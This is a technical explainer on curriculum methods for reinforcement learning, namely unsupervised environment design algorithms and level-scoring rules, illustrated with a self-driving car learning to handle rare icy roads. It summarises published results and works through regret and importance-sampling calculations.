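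However, the generator also gets no reward for a level that the antagonist hasn't learned yet. It isn't rewarded for building the icy bend until one of the two agents discovers that the bend is safe at low speed. Dennis and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tried a generator that filled in the maze square by square. Before training, it produced mostly impossible mazes, so neither agent could learn and the generator got no useful signal. The shortest paths through the mazes that the agents solved averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the design that placed walls one at a time.

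PAIRED can also favor easy levels over hard ones. In the mazes, an agent that reaches the goal on step M of at most N earns 1 − 0.9 · M/N. With a limit of 250 steps, if the protagonist fails on two mazes that the antagonist solves in 25 and 125 steps, the generator earns 0.91 for the first and 0.55 for the second. The generator therefore earns the most from the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve. Once the protagonist learns that maze, the generator has to build a harder one.

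### The minimax-regret guarantee

A minimax-regret policy is one whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues illustrate this with six policies and five levels. One policy earns 75 on every level. Each of the other five fails on a different level, earning 0 there and 100 on the other four. If all levels are equally likely, each of these five policies averages 80, so training on random levels favors them over the reliable one. But their largest regret is 100, while the reliable policy's is 25.

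The paper proves a general version of this result. Suppose every return counts as either a success or a failure, and the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread within either. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, a minimax-regret policy does too. A policy that maximizes its worst return has no such guarantee. If one level is impossible, that policy may fail every level in exchange for a slightly higher return on the impossible one.

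This guarantee could be valuable for rare hazards because regret doesn't depend on how common a level is. An avoidable crash counts just as much on a road that appears once in ten million drives as on an everyday one. The ideal distribution for estimating an average, p|f|, would give the rare road far less weight. But ignoring frequency can also lower the average score. If one of the five bolder policies fails only on a level that occurs once in a million episodes, it averages almost 100, nearly 25 points more per episode than the reliable policy.

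The guarantee also concerns average return within each level. Suppose a driver picks one of the five bolder policies at random before each drive. This driver averages 80 on every level, so its largest regret is 20, less than the reliable policy's 25, but it fails on one drive in five. The theorem excludes this case by requiring every policy's return to count clearly as a success or a failure, but trained agents often choose actions at random. If a crash is unacceptable, its penalty must be large enough that even a small chance of one produces high regret.

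PAIRED is guaranteed to produce a minimax-regret policy only at a Nash equilibrium, where no network can improve its own payoff by changing its behavior alone. The guarantee also requires that the generator and antagonist couldn't do better by changing together. They then act as a single player whose gain is always the protagonist's loss, so the standard minimax theorem for such two-player games applies. Without this second condition, Dennis and colleagues show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, so the protagonist may still drive poorly if the antagonist does. They do not prove that training reaches an equilibrium.

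In the original maze experiments, agents trained with PAIRED transferred better to mazes designed by people than agents trained with the alternatives. They solved a spiral labyrinth in 40 percent of trials and a branching maze in 18 percent. Agents trained against a generator that minimized their return solved the labyrinth in 10 percent of trials and never solved the branching maze. Agents trained on random mazes solved neither. Each figure comes from 50 trials.

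The comparison with random mazes was probably too favorable to PAIRED, because a baseline that can't easily produce complex levels makes any method of finding them look better. According to *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, the random generator had only 25 wall blocks, while PAIRED could place up to 50. When both had 50, agents trained on random mazes did better than PAIRED's.

### Training only on replayed levels

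*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* connects PLR to the same guarantee. It describes PLR as a game in which a curator supplies some of the agent's levels, choosing those with the most regret, and a generator supplies the rest at random. The random levels can pull the agent away from the minimax-regret policy, because small gains on many ordinary levels may outweigh protection against a few difficult ones during training.

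At an equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most twice the range of possible returns times the share of training on random levels. If returns range from −1,000 to 20, the range is 1,020. With half of training on random levels, the bound on the excess is also 1,020, which is uninformative because regret can never be larger than that. The bound falls to 102 with 5 percent of training on random levels, and to 0 with none.

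The actual excess can also be large. In an example from the same paper, where returns range from 0 to 100 and half of training is on random levels, the worst-case regret rises from 50 to nearly 75.

Robust PLR therefore trains only on replayed levels. The agent still plays new levels, but the program uses those episodes only to score the levels and decide which to keep. The guarantee assumes that the curator finds the levels with the highest true regret, but in practice the program chooses from the levels in its buffer using estimated scores. As with PAIRED, there is no proof that training reaches an equilibrium.

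This change makes scoring errors more serious for hazards. If ordinary PLR uses new levels for half its episodes, icy roads keep at least half their usual share of training, whatever their scores. Robust PLR removes that minimum, so an icy road whose score is too low to enter the buffer gets no training, and its exposure ratio is 0.

In tests, robust PLR did better than both PLR and PAIRED. One test trained agents on random mazes with up to 25 blocks and tried them on eight kinds of difficult maze. Another trained simulated cars on random racetracks and tried them on 20 tracks modeled on Formula One circuits. The comparison also included REPAIRED, which combines PAIRED's generator with replay:

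| Training method | Mean return, mazes | Mean return, Formula One tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

Robust PLR used half of its episodes only to score new levels, so it made half as many policy updates as PLR. When it ran for twice as many maze episodes to match PLR's number of updates, its mean return rose to 0.7, and its advantage over PLR was statistically significant. On the racetracks, it clearly outperformed PLR even with half the updates.

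The racing result also has some bearing on worst cases, since Robust PLR had a higher average minimum over ten attempts than the other methods on many of the tracks. But the environment did not penalize cars for driving off the edge of the map, so the test measured skill on difficult tracks more than the ability to avoid disasters.

The racetrack settings differed greatly from those of the original PLR experiments. The program selected 70 percent of replays by age and the rest by the scores themselves, at a temperature of 1. The score probably affected training mainly by determining which 8,000 tracks stayed in the buffer. Whether a hazard gets into the buffer may matter more than its exact rank there.

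PAIRED did so badly on the racetracks because its generator found simple tracks where the antagonist happened to do better than the protagonist. The protagonist learned habits that eventually left it unable to drive the ordinary tracks. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) proposes changes to PAIRED's training, including bonuses that keep the generator and both agents from settling too early on a few choices. With these changes, PAIRED performed about as well as the replay methods on mazes, racetracks and a walking robot, so the earlier failure was not necessarily due to generating levels.

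### Editing difficult levels

Robust PLR can keep useful levels but can't modify them. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which makes small random changes to levels that the agent has just replayed. In a maze, an edit might add or remove a few blocks or move the goal. The agent then plays the edited level without training on it, and ACCEL adds the level to the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough.

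ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so editing one useful level can produce others. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes an option to edit the levels where regret minus return is largest. This suits hazards because it gives severe losses extra weight. For the icy bend that is safe at low speed, regret is 1,015 and return is −1,000, so the value is 2,015.

The assumption is reasonable for variations on a known hazard. Moving a patch of ice a meter along the bend will probably change the regret only a little. But adding the first patch to a dry road might raise the regret from 0 to 1,000, and the dry road's regret doesn't predict this jump. How quickly ACCEL finds the first icy road therefore depends on the editor. If one edit in 100 adds ice, finding that road will take about 100 edits on average, compared with 10,000 roads from the ordinary generator.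 If no edit can add ice, ACCEL can only vary icy roads that the generator has already produced.

In the maze experiments, ACCEL started with empty rooms and soon produced more complex mazes than the other methods. Its agents solved 53 percent of much larger 51 × 51 test mazes, compared with 25 percent for robust PLR. Agents trained with any other method failed. Successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, a strategy that works for any maze whose walls are all connected.

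The second test used a two-legged robot that had to cross stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. ACCEL reached about 75 percent of the best possible performance, almost three times as much as robust PLR. It solved 12 percent of a separate set of extremely difficult courses, compared with 1 percent for robust PLR.

The weaker methods may have failed partly because falling carried a penalty of 100. Many of the random courses were too hard to learn from, and the paper suggests that some agents learned to avoid falling by not walking. A car that trains on too much ice could likewise learn not to drive. Starting with easy courses made a large difference for the walking robot, so a designer might introduce severe hazards gradually, after the agent has learned the basic task.

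### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Two recent comparisons give different rankings. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) compared random levels, robust PLR and ACCEL in a small grid world where agents follow instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square." They generated the instructions and the levels separately, so only 2.7 percent of the combinations were solvable. Many instructions, for example, mentioned an object that wasn't in the level.

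Agents trained on random combinations solved almost nothing. Robust PLR and ACCEL gradually filled their buffers almost entirely with solvable problems. The two methods had about the same average success rate, but ACCEL did better on the problems where agents failed most often. Performance on those problems is closer to what matters for hazards, though here a failure meant only an unfinished task.

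When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues generated instructions to match the objects in each level, 83.4 percent of the problems were solvable. Random sampling then reached about 92 percent success, matching Robust PLR and ACCEL, which improved by only 1 to 3 percent. Prioritizing levels therefore helped most when useful ones were rare. This is encouraging for rare hazards, but the useful problems here earned a reward that the program could easily detect.

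ACCEL also performed worse when its edits were too small. The main experiments made 7 to 10 changes at a time. Performance dropped by about 40 percent with a single change and about 15 percent with three, but was nearly the same with 20.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* found a much less favorable result for PLR. It tested several methods on Craftax, a large survival game in which agents must gather materials and make tools before they can fight stronger enemies. Plain PPO, with a new random world for every episode, reached an average return of 41.59. PLR did no better, and neither did reusing random levels for a while or favoring levels that the agent solves about half the time.

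The new method, DiCode, reached a return of 48.55. It uses a language model to write code for new levels, based on the agent's recent successes and failures. The code can change the starting equipment, the enemies and the rules. DiCode's agents defeated one type of late-game enemy in 15 percent of episodes, while agents from the other methods never did. When the language model could choose only a goal and not change the level, the return fell to 42.82. DiCode also spends 20 percent of its training on the unmodified game, which guarantees some practice under ordinary conditions.

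The two studies don't support a general ranking, since the first leaves out PAIRED and the second leaves out both PAIRED and ACCEL. But the Craftax result suggests checking whether a simulator's random seeds vary the hazard before choosing a method. In Craftax, PLR could choose only among seeds that changed the terrain but not the skills the game required. If a driving simulator's seeds change only the shape of the road, PLR has no icy roads to choose from, however well it scores danger.

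## Choosing a score that recognizes dangerous levels

The car won't practice on icy roads if their scores are too low, even if a generator produces plenty of them. PLR and PAIRED are both meant to favor levels with high regret, but computing regret requires the best policy for every level, which is rarely available. Practical methods estimate regret from a few drives or use some other sign that the car has something to learn.

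### Seven ways to score a level

Several scores start from the errors in the car's predictions. At step t of a drive, the value error is

A_t = δ_t + γλ·δ_(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ_(t+2) + …

where δ is the TD error at each step and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With λ at 0, the value error is just the TD error. With λ at 1, it is the return the car actually collected from step t onward, minus the return it predicted. A positive value error means that the drive went better than predicted.

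Absolute value loss, the usual score in *Prioritized Level Replay*, is the average of |A_t| over the drive. It counts good and bad surprises equally. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* warns that this score can favor policies with highly variable results, and proposes two alternatives that are closer to regret.

The first, positive value loss, is the average of max(A_t, 0). It counts only the moments that went better than predicted, since these suggest the car can beat its usual performance. The second, maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), takes the highest return the car has ever achieved on the level, subtracts the value predicted at each moment, and averages the differences over the drive. If rewards arrive throughout the drive, the program uses only the prediction at the start.

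PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's advantage over the protagonist. The comparison below uses the antagonist's average return instead of the best return that Dennis and colleagues used.

Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the share of drives that succeed. It peaks at 0.25 when the car succeeds half the time, and it is 0 when the car always succeeds or always fails. We can read p as the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p as the remaining room for improvement.

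Two scores date from 2026. Maximised negative advantage (MNA) measures how far a drive's outcome fell below the best outcome expected at any point along the way. Parameter Change Environment Design (PACE) measures how much the policy's parameters change when the car trains on the level.

### Five roads compared

Suppose a safe drive usually returns 20 and a crash returns −1,000. The car trains on five roads:

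- **Half survived:** The car brakes for a visible patch of ice on half of its drives and crashes on the rest.
- **Never survived:** Braking would also work here, but the car has never tried it and always crashes.
- **Unavoidable:** No driver can cross the ice.
- **Gravel:** Every drive is safe, but random bumps make the return either 15 or 25.
- **Rare crash:** One drive in 1,000 ends in a crash that a more careful driver would avoid.

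The table assumes that the car has learned the average return on each road and makes one prediction per drive, with λ at 1. The antagonist drives perfectly, so its advantage equals the true regret. The scores are averages over many drives:

| Score | Half survived | Never survived | Unavoidable | Gravel | Rare crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value loss | 510 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Positive value loss | 255 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
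| MaxMC | 510 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Antagonist's advantage | 510 | 1,020 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Learnability | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| MNA | 255 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| PACE (simplified) | 65,025 | 0 | 0 | 6.25 | 260 |

The scores have different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. All seven are high for the hazard that the car sometimes survives. Only the antagonist's advantage distinguishes the hazard the car has never survived from the unavoidable one, and only because this antagonist can already brake. Four of the scores rank harmless gravel above the road with the rare crash.

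The scores change when the hazard is new and the car still predicts a return of 20. On the half-survived road, every drive goes either as predicted or much worse, so positive value loss is 0. MaxMC is also 0, because the best past return and the prediction are both 20. Absolute value loss and MNA both average 510. On the never-survived road, MaxMC is −1,020, because it can detect that the car could do better only after at least one success.

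Learnability doesn't depend on the car's predictions, but it also doesn't depend on how severe a crash is. If each crash only scratched the bumper, with a penalty of 10, the road the car survives half the time would still score 0.25, and the road where it rarely crashes would still score 0.001.

PLR makes the rare crash even harder to detect because it scores a level from the latest drive alone. A crash raises the absolute value loss on that road from about 1 to 1,019, which would put the road at the top of the ranking. The car soon replays the road, almost certainly without crashing, and the score drops back to about 1, so the crash may lead to only one extra drive. With positive value loss, it wouldn't lead to any, because the score after a crash is 0.

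### What the usual scores select

These calculations assume accurate predictions, but real value functions are often much less accurate. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested the usual scores in JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot uses laser range readings to avoid obstacles on the way to a goal. They collected 2,500 levels on which a PLR-trained policy's success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, then compared the scores with the levels' learnability.

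MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that it also prioritized levels the robot had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function caused these problems, because a robot that sees only part of its surroundings can't predict its return well.

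They also measured which levels each method kept in its buffer during training:

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% |
| PLR, MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% |
| Random levels | 0.01 | 69% |
| Selected by learnability | 0.22 | 59% |

By this measure, the usual scores selected levels about as well as chance. The robot's high success rates show that most levels in the buffer were already easy for it, so the low learnability doesn't mean that the buffer was full of unsolved levels, which might have high regret.

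Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), scores levels by p(1 − p) directly. In JaxNav, SFL tested the current policy on 5,000 random levels after every 50 updates, then trained it only on the 100 with the highest learnability. The tests lengthened training only from about 42 minutes to 46, because the simulator ran thousands of levels in parallel and the tests needed no gradients. They would add much more time in a slow driving simulator.

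Rutherford and colleagues also wanted a test of robustness that didn't depend on a few hand-designed levels. They used conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result over the worst cases. The test has four steps:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels that are solvable.
2. Run the trained policy ten times on each.
3. Select the levels with the lowest success rates, such as the worst 1 percent.
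4. Run the policy again on those levels and report the new average.

The second run helps distinguish levels where the policy is weak from levels where it was unlucky in the first run. If a policy had the same 90 percent success rate on every level, the 1 percent of levels with the worst first-run results would show about 58 percent success in that run and about 90 percent in the second.

In JaxNav with a single robot, all the methods had similar success rates across all levels, but SFL did better on the worst ones. SFL was also the most robust method in ordinary mazes, although most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed ones. The only method that matched SFL in JaxNav used a score of 1 − p on levels known to be solvable, which is close to true regret. The same score performed poorly when it could also select unsolvable levels. Regret therefore worked well as a goal, but the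 usual methods estimated it poorly.

The CVaR test is a much better check for hazards than an overall average, but it counts a crash and a harmless timeout as the same failure. Ten drives would also miss the rare crash about 99 percent of the time, so that road would probably not be among the worst levels.

Rutherford and colleagues found that learnability worked best in JaxNav when its peak was moved from 50 percent success to 60 percent. A peak at 99 percent, which a designer might choose to catch rare crashes, performed poorly, possibly because most levels with a success rate near 99 percent are just easy.

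SFL applies only to deterministic environments where each attempt either succeeds or fails. Within that setting, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* also uses learnability to select which levels to replay and which to base new levels on.

### Scoring drives that went badly

For hazards, it seems natural to score the drives that went worse than expected. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, do this with MNA. For each step of a drive, they compute the car's prospects, which are the rewards it has collected so far plus the discounted value it predicts for the rest. Starting from step t, the prospects after j more steps are

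U_j = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + … + γ^(j−1)·r_(t+j−1) + γ^j·V(s_(t+j))

where r is a reward and V(s) is the predicted value of a state. The estimated regret over n steps is the best of these prospects minus the last:

G_t^(n) = max(U_0, …, U_n) − U_n

If the car's prospects are 10 at the start of a drive and 18 halfway through, and it then crashes for a total return of −1,000, the estimate at the start is 18 − (−1,000) = 1,018. MNA combines different values of n, giving longer stretches less weight, and averages the result over the drive:

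MNA = C · (1/T) · Σ_t (1 − λ) · Σ_n λⁿ · G_t^(n)

T is the number of steps in the drive. C is 1 if the agent has ever solved the level and 0 if it hasn't.

The reasoning is that the best policy should do at least as well as the car's best prospects, because it could take the same actions up to the point where the car had those prospects and then continue from there. This holds only if the predictions are accurate and the environment is deterministic. Suppose that ice appears at random on half of all drives and no driver can avoid it. The car's average return is −490 and no policy can improve on it, so the true regret is 0. But a drive that ends in a crash still scores −490 − (−1,000) = 510, and the average score is 255, the same as on the half-survived road, where the car could learn to brake every time.

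The factor C keeps impossible roads from scoring high. Without it, a crash on an impossible road would score 1,020 if the car had wrongly predicted a return of 20. The never-survived road would also score 1,020 on the first drive, but there the score would be exactly right. Setting C to 0 removes each road from the curriculum until the car happens to succeed on it. A robust version of PLR that uses this score may therefore never train on a hazard that the car has yet to survive.

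Mead and colleagues tested the score in mazes, in mazes with a key and a locked door, and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In most random mazes the agent can ignore the key, but all the test mazes of that type require it. A useful training level is therefore rare and needs new behavior, much like an icy road. The average success rates on the test levels were:

| Score | Mazes, PLR | Mazes, ACCEL | Key mazes, PLR | Key mazes, ACCEL | Sokoban, PLR | Sokoban, ACCEL |
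|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNA | 92% | 91% | 84% | 90% | 36% | 21% |
| MaxMC | 83% | 86% | 29% | 72% | 36% | 51% |
| Positive value loss | 75% | 87% | 3% | 45% | 13% | 16% |

Changing only the score made the largest difference in the key mazes with PLR, raising the success rate from 29 to 84 percent. Random levels gave 52 percent, so MaxMC and positive value loss made PLR much worse than no prioritization. Learnability gave 68 percent. Mead and colleagues suggest that the final result of an attempt contains too little information when an added feature creates a small group of much harder levels.

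MNA isn't better in Sokoban, where most random puzzles are impossible and many of the solvable ones are difficult. Mead and colleagues suspect that MaxMC has the advantage in such cases because difficult levels are already common among those with a nonzero score. A driving simulator in which only one road in 10,000 has ice is more like the key mazes.

PAIRED also performed very poorly in the key mazes, probably because its antagonist hadn't learned to use the key either. On the road that the agent has never survived, a real antagonist's advantage would likewise be 0 instead of 1,020 until the antagonist learned to brake.

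### Measuring how much the policy changes

PACE doesn't estimate regret. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, collect a drive on a level, make a provisional policy update from it, and compute

score = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / step size

where θ is the list of the policy's parameters and the numerator is the squared length of the change. The motivation is a short derivation. For a small update, the improvement on the level is approximately the gradient of the return multiplied by the parameter change. If the update follows that gradient exactly, the change equals the step size times the gradient, so the improvement is the squared length of the change divided by the step size.

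Real updates estimate the gradient from a limited number of drives, so noise also contributes to the score. The PACE entries in the five-road table show this effect in a simplified case, with a step size of 1 and a one-parameter policy. On every road except the never-survived one, the car is equally likely to drive fast or slowly, so each drive's gradient is half the size of the value error. Speed makes no difference on gravel, so the true gradient there is 0, but the value error of 5 gives an estimated gradient of 2.5 and a score of 6.25. Averaging over more drives would reduce this noise.

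In the same example, the rare crash scores far above gravel because squaring gives extra weight to severe losses. But the experiments limited the length of the gradient, to 0.5 in the maze tests. If the simplified example used that limit without scaling down its rewards, the half-survived road, the gravel and the rare-crash road would all score 0.25. A designer who wants PACE to reflect severity needs to check this limit.

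Yuan and colleagues compared PACE with random levels, PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL on 12 hand-designed mazes. PACE solved 83 percent on average, and PLR, the next best, solved 70 percent. The interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, was 96.4 percent for PACE and 80.8 percent for PLR. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, at 80 to 99.7 percent for PACE and 61 to 95 percent for PLR. PACE also solved 72.3 percent of much larger mazes.

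The PACE paper chose the settings using the same 12 mazes it reports scores on, so those scores may be too optimistic. It also doesn't compare PACE with learnability or MNA, its strongest competitors.

On Craftax, the survival game, PACE averaged a reward of 31.2, compared with 27.7 for random levels and 25.4 for PLR. The main text and the appendix give different summary statistics for this test, but PACE leads in both. The Craftax results suggest that a better score can make level selection useful in a game where PLR has struggled to beat random levels, but none of the tests measured rare or severe failures.

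### Regret that practice cannot reduce

Even an exact measure of regret can keep an agent practicing the wrong levels. Suppose two roads look identical to the car, but one has invisible ice in the left lane and the other has it in the right lane. The position of the ice is an aleatoric parameter, a feature of the environment that the agent can't determine before acting. A driver who knew which road it was would always choose the safe lane and get a return of 20. The car can do no better than choose at random, which gives an average return of −490 and a regret of 510 on each road. Favoring one lane would lower its regret on one road but raise it on the other.

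Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this irreducible regret. Their example is a T-shaped maze where the goal is in one of two arms and the agent can't see which. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong arm earns −1, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 1. Ordinary mazes earn at most 0.9, so their regret is always lower. A curriculum that maximizes regret therefore eventually uses only the T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve ordinary ones.

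On the roads, the same problem could leave the car dangerous in places where it could easily learn to be safe. If it crashes on a visible patch of ice in 40 percent of drives, its regret there is 408, which is below the 510 for the invisible ice, so the curriculum keeps choosing the invisible ice. A minimax-regret policy only has to keep its regret at or below 510 everywhere, so it could crash on the visible ice in half of all drives.

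The practical scores don't solve this problem. If the car chooses its lane at random, learnability stays at its maximum of 0.25 on both roads. PACE also gives both roads a high score, because an update on either one improves the car's return there. But the two updates push the policy in opposite directions, so training on both produces no lasting progress.

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter goal called Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. It works in stages:

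1. Find a minimax-regret policy and note which levels the curriculum used.
2. Fix the policy's behavior in every situation that could arise on those levels.
3. Find the lowest worst-case regret on the remaining levels, changing the policy only in other situations.
4. Repeat until the curriculum has used every level.

Each stage leaves regret on earlier levels unchanged and can't increase the worst-case regret on the remaining ones. In the driving example, the car would first learn to choose a lane at random on the two identical roads, then practice braking for visible ice.

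Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this with a series of level buffers. It runs robust PLR on the first buffer for a fixed time, then starts a new one and rejects levels that the agent can't distinguish from earlier ones. In one test, an agent had to pick the correct lever out of 64, and the answer was visible on some levels and hidden on others. Rewards and penalties were ten times larger when it was hidden. Robust PLR trained its agent almost entirely on levels with hidden answers, and the agent failed when the answer was visible. The ReMiDi agent always chose correctly when the answer was visible, and both agents did no better than chance when it was hidden.

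In another test, four simulated robots learned to walk, but some levels instead required them to guess a hidden action for a large reward or penalty. ReMiDi achieved average walking returns of 193 to 344, compared with −50 to 126 for robust PLR.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce irreducible regret, which they note hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that those benchmarks used inaccurate estimates of regret, so the problem may become more common as estimates improve. ReMiDi also needs to know which situations can occur on which levels. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their tests, but a realistic driving simulator would probably need a learned approximation.

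### Matching the score to the hazard

For a hazard that the agent sometimes survives, learnability is a good starting point, but it needs a measure of severity. Rutherford and colleagues suggest that the variance of the return could replace p(1 − p) when outcomes aren't just success or failure. With two possible returns, this variance is p(1 − p) times the square of the difference between them. It is 260,100 for the road the agent survives half the time, about 1,040 for the rare crash and 25 for gravel. If the rare crash only scratched the bumper and lowered the return by 10, its variance would be about 0.1. Large but harmless swings in reward also produce high variance, so they would need a separate check.

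If the agent has never survived a hazard, the program needs outside evidence that survival is possible. In a maze, a search algorithm can check for a path to the goal. On a road, the evidence could come from a slow scripted driver or a person. The program can then score the level as (1 − p) times the loss from failure, which is 1,020 for the road the agent has never survived. This method still misses any hazard that the outside driver can't survive either.

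An unavoidable crash teaches no driving skill, so a score of 0 is reasonable. But a designer should check that the simulator gives the car realistic alternatives. If the car could stop before the ice for a penalty of 5, the best return would be −5 and the regret would be 995. If the simulator left out that option, the level would score 0 even though stopping before the ice is an important skill to learn.

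When a crash happens once in 1,000 drives, the main problem is observing it. It takes about 3,000 drives on a road to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one crash, so checking 5,000 roads takes about 15 million drives. If the ice is instead a fixed part of the level, a few drives on an icy road are enough to reveal the danger.

These scores have different units, so the program can't simply combine them in one ranking. It could instead reserve part of the buffer for each kind of hazard and rank levels within each part. ReMiDi's staged approach can keep invisible ice from dominating the rest of training, but it can't determine which lane the car should prefer. That depends on how often each lane is icy in deployment, which none of these scores measures.

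## Correcting for a distorted mix of levels

A car that can't see which lane is icy has to rely on how often each lane is icy, and any method that selects levels changes those frequencies. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call the resulting mismatch between training and deployment "curriculum-induced covariate shift". In their example, a self-driving car practices on icy roads so often that it assumes ice is common and drives slowly in fair weather.

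The base distribution in this section is the mix of conditions in deployment. Suppose fast driving returns 20 on a dry road and −1,000 on invisible ice, while slow driving returns 15 on both. If one drive in 10,000 is icy, fast driving averages 19.9 and is the better choice. If half the training drives are icy, fast driving averages −490, so the car learns to drive slowly and loses about 5 points on nearly every real drive. Slow driving becomes the better choice in training once ice reaches about 0.49 percent of drives, only 49 times its rate in deployment.

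*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) describes a similar failure with a different cause. It trains a driving policy against simulated traffic that behaves dangerously. Without constraints on that traffic, the policy can become overly conservative because the scenarios give it no useful signal about how to avoid an accident. Restoring the true frequencies wouldn't supply that signal, so the method selects scenarios by learnability instead.

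### When the mix matters

The best action depends on how likely each hidden condition is, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. By Bayes' rule,

P(x | history) ∝ P(x) · P(history | x)

where x is the hidden condition, such as ice on the next bend. A curriculum changes P(x), the frequency of ice. It doesn't change P(history | x), which depends on the physics of the simulator. If only one value of x fits the history, its probability is 1 at any ice rate, and the distortion does no harm. Otherwise, x is an aleatoric parameter at that moment, and the distortion can change the best action.

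For example, suppose the true ice rate is 6.25 percent and the curriculum raises it to 50 percent:

| What the car has observed | Probability of ice, true rate | Probability of ice, curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing informative | 6.25% | 50% |
| A slight slip, 99 times as likely on ice | 87% | 99% |
| A sensor reading that occurs only on ice | 100% | 100% |

The distortion matters most before the first sign of ice and hardly at all once the car is sliding.

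This argument also requires shared support, which means every condition in deployment has some chance of appearing in training. A car that was never trained on snow may drive badly on it, even when the snow is clearly visible.

A distorted mix can even help when the agent can tell situations apart. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) analyzes a model with four situations, each of which the learner masters after one example. With two training examples, copying the deployment frequencies gives an expected skill of 0.575, compared with 0.438 for equal practice on each situation. With 20 examples, equal practice gives the higher expected skill, 0.997 compared with 0.976. The model leaves out forgetting, which would give the learner another reason to keep practicing rare situations.

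### The fruit-choice experiment

Jiang and colleagues built a game in which the agent passes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors on the way, and eats either an apple or a banana in the last room. Only one fruit is correct on each level, and the agent can't tell which, so the right decision depends on how often each fruit is correct. A correct apple earns 3, a correct banana earns 10, and the wrong fruit earns nothing.

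The apple is correct on 70 percent of levels, so always eating the apple averages 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, while always eating the banana averages 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. The apple would be the better choice only if it were correct on more than 10/13 of levels, or about 77 percent.

An agent that always eats the banana has a regret of 3 on apple levels and 0 on banana levels. A curriculum that maximizes regret therefore selects apple levels until the agent switches to apples. The agent's regret is then 10 on banana levels, so the curriculum selects those until the agent switches back.

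Even if this process converged, the agent would learn the wrong policy. The minimax-regret policy eats the banana 10/13 of the time, which makes its regret about 2.3 on both kinds of level. Under the true frequencies, its average reward is 2.79 instead of 3.0.

In the experiment, the share of apple levels swung widely under robust PLR, which had the lowest return of the three methods tested. Random levels had the right share of apples, but the agent struggled to get through the rooms and its return leveled off at about 1.0. The third method, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, used robust PLR to choose the rooms but redrew the correct fruit at the true 70 percent rate. Its agent solved levels with more rooms and learned to choose the banana.

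They also tested levels where the apple was correct 50 or 30 percent of the time. The distortion did less harm there, because the curriculum had to change the mix further before the apple became the better choice.

Naive grounding works well in this game because the correct fruit affects only the final reward, so the agent practices the same rooms and doors whichever fruit is correct. Ice, however, changes how the car moves throughout the drive. If the program always redraws ice at its true rate, the driving agent rarely practices recovering from a skid.

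### Why weights for whole levels break down

Another option is to train on icy tracks and give each track the importance weight p/q. This worked well when drives differed only in whether they had ice. But a track has many parts, and its weight is the product of the weights of its parts.

Take a simplified track of 20 independent tiles, with ice on 50 percent of tiles in training and 6.25 percent in reality. An icy tile has a weight of 0.0625 / 0.5 = 0.125, and a dry tile has a weight of 0.9375 / 0.5 = 1.875. The mean weight is 1, but the mean squared weight is

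0.5 × 0.125² + 0.5 × 1.875² ≈ 1.77

per tile. Raising the unrounded value to the 20th power gives about 87,000 for the whole track.

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains how to convert this into an effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative. When the mean weight is 1, the effective sample size is about the number of samples divided by the mean squared weight. A million training tracks are therefore only about as informative as 12 tracks from the true distribution.

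Most of the data is wasted because the two distributions barely overlap. A typical training track has ten icy tiles and a weight of about 0.0000005. About 87 percent of real tracks have at most two icy tiles, but only about one in 5,000 training tracks does. A completely dry track has a weight of about 288,000 and comes up once in a million training tracks. Nearly every update would be close to zero, and a rare dry track would cause an enormous one.

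Discarding tracks instead of weighting them is no better. Rejection sampling does this by keeping each sample with a probability that makes the kept samples follow the target distribution. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) shows that the expected number of tries per kept sample grows exponentially with the number of independent components. Here, rejection sampling would keep about one in 288,000 training tracks.

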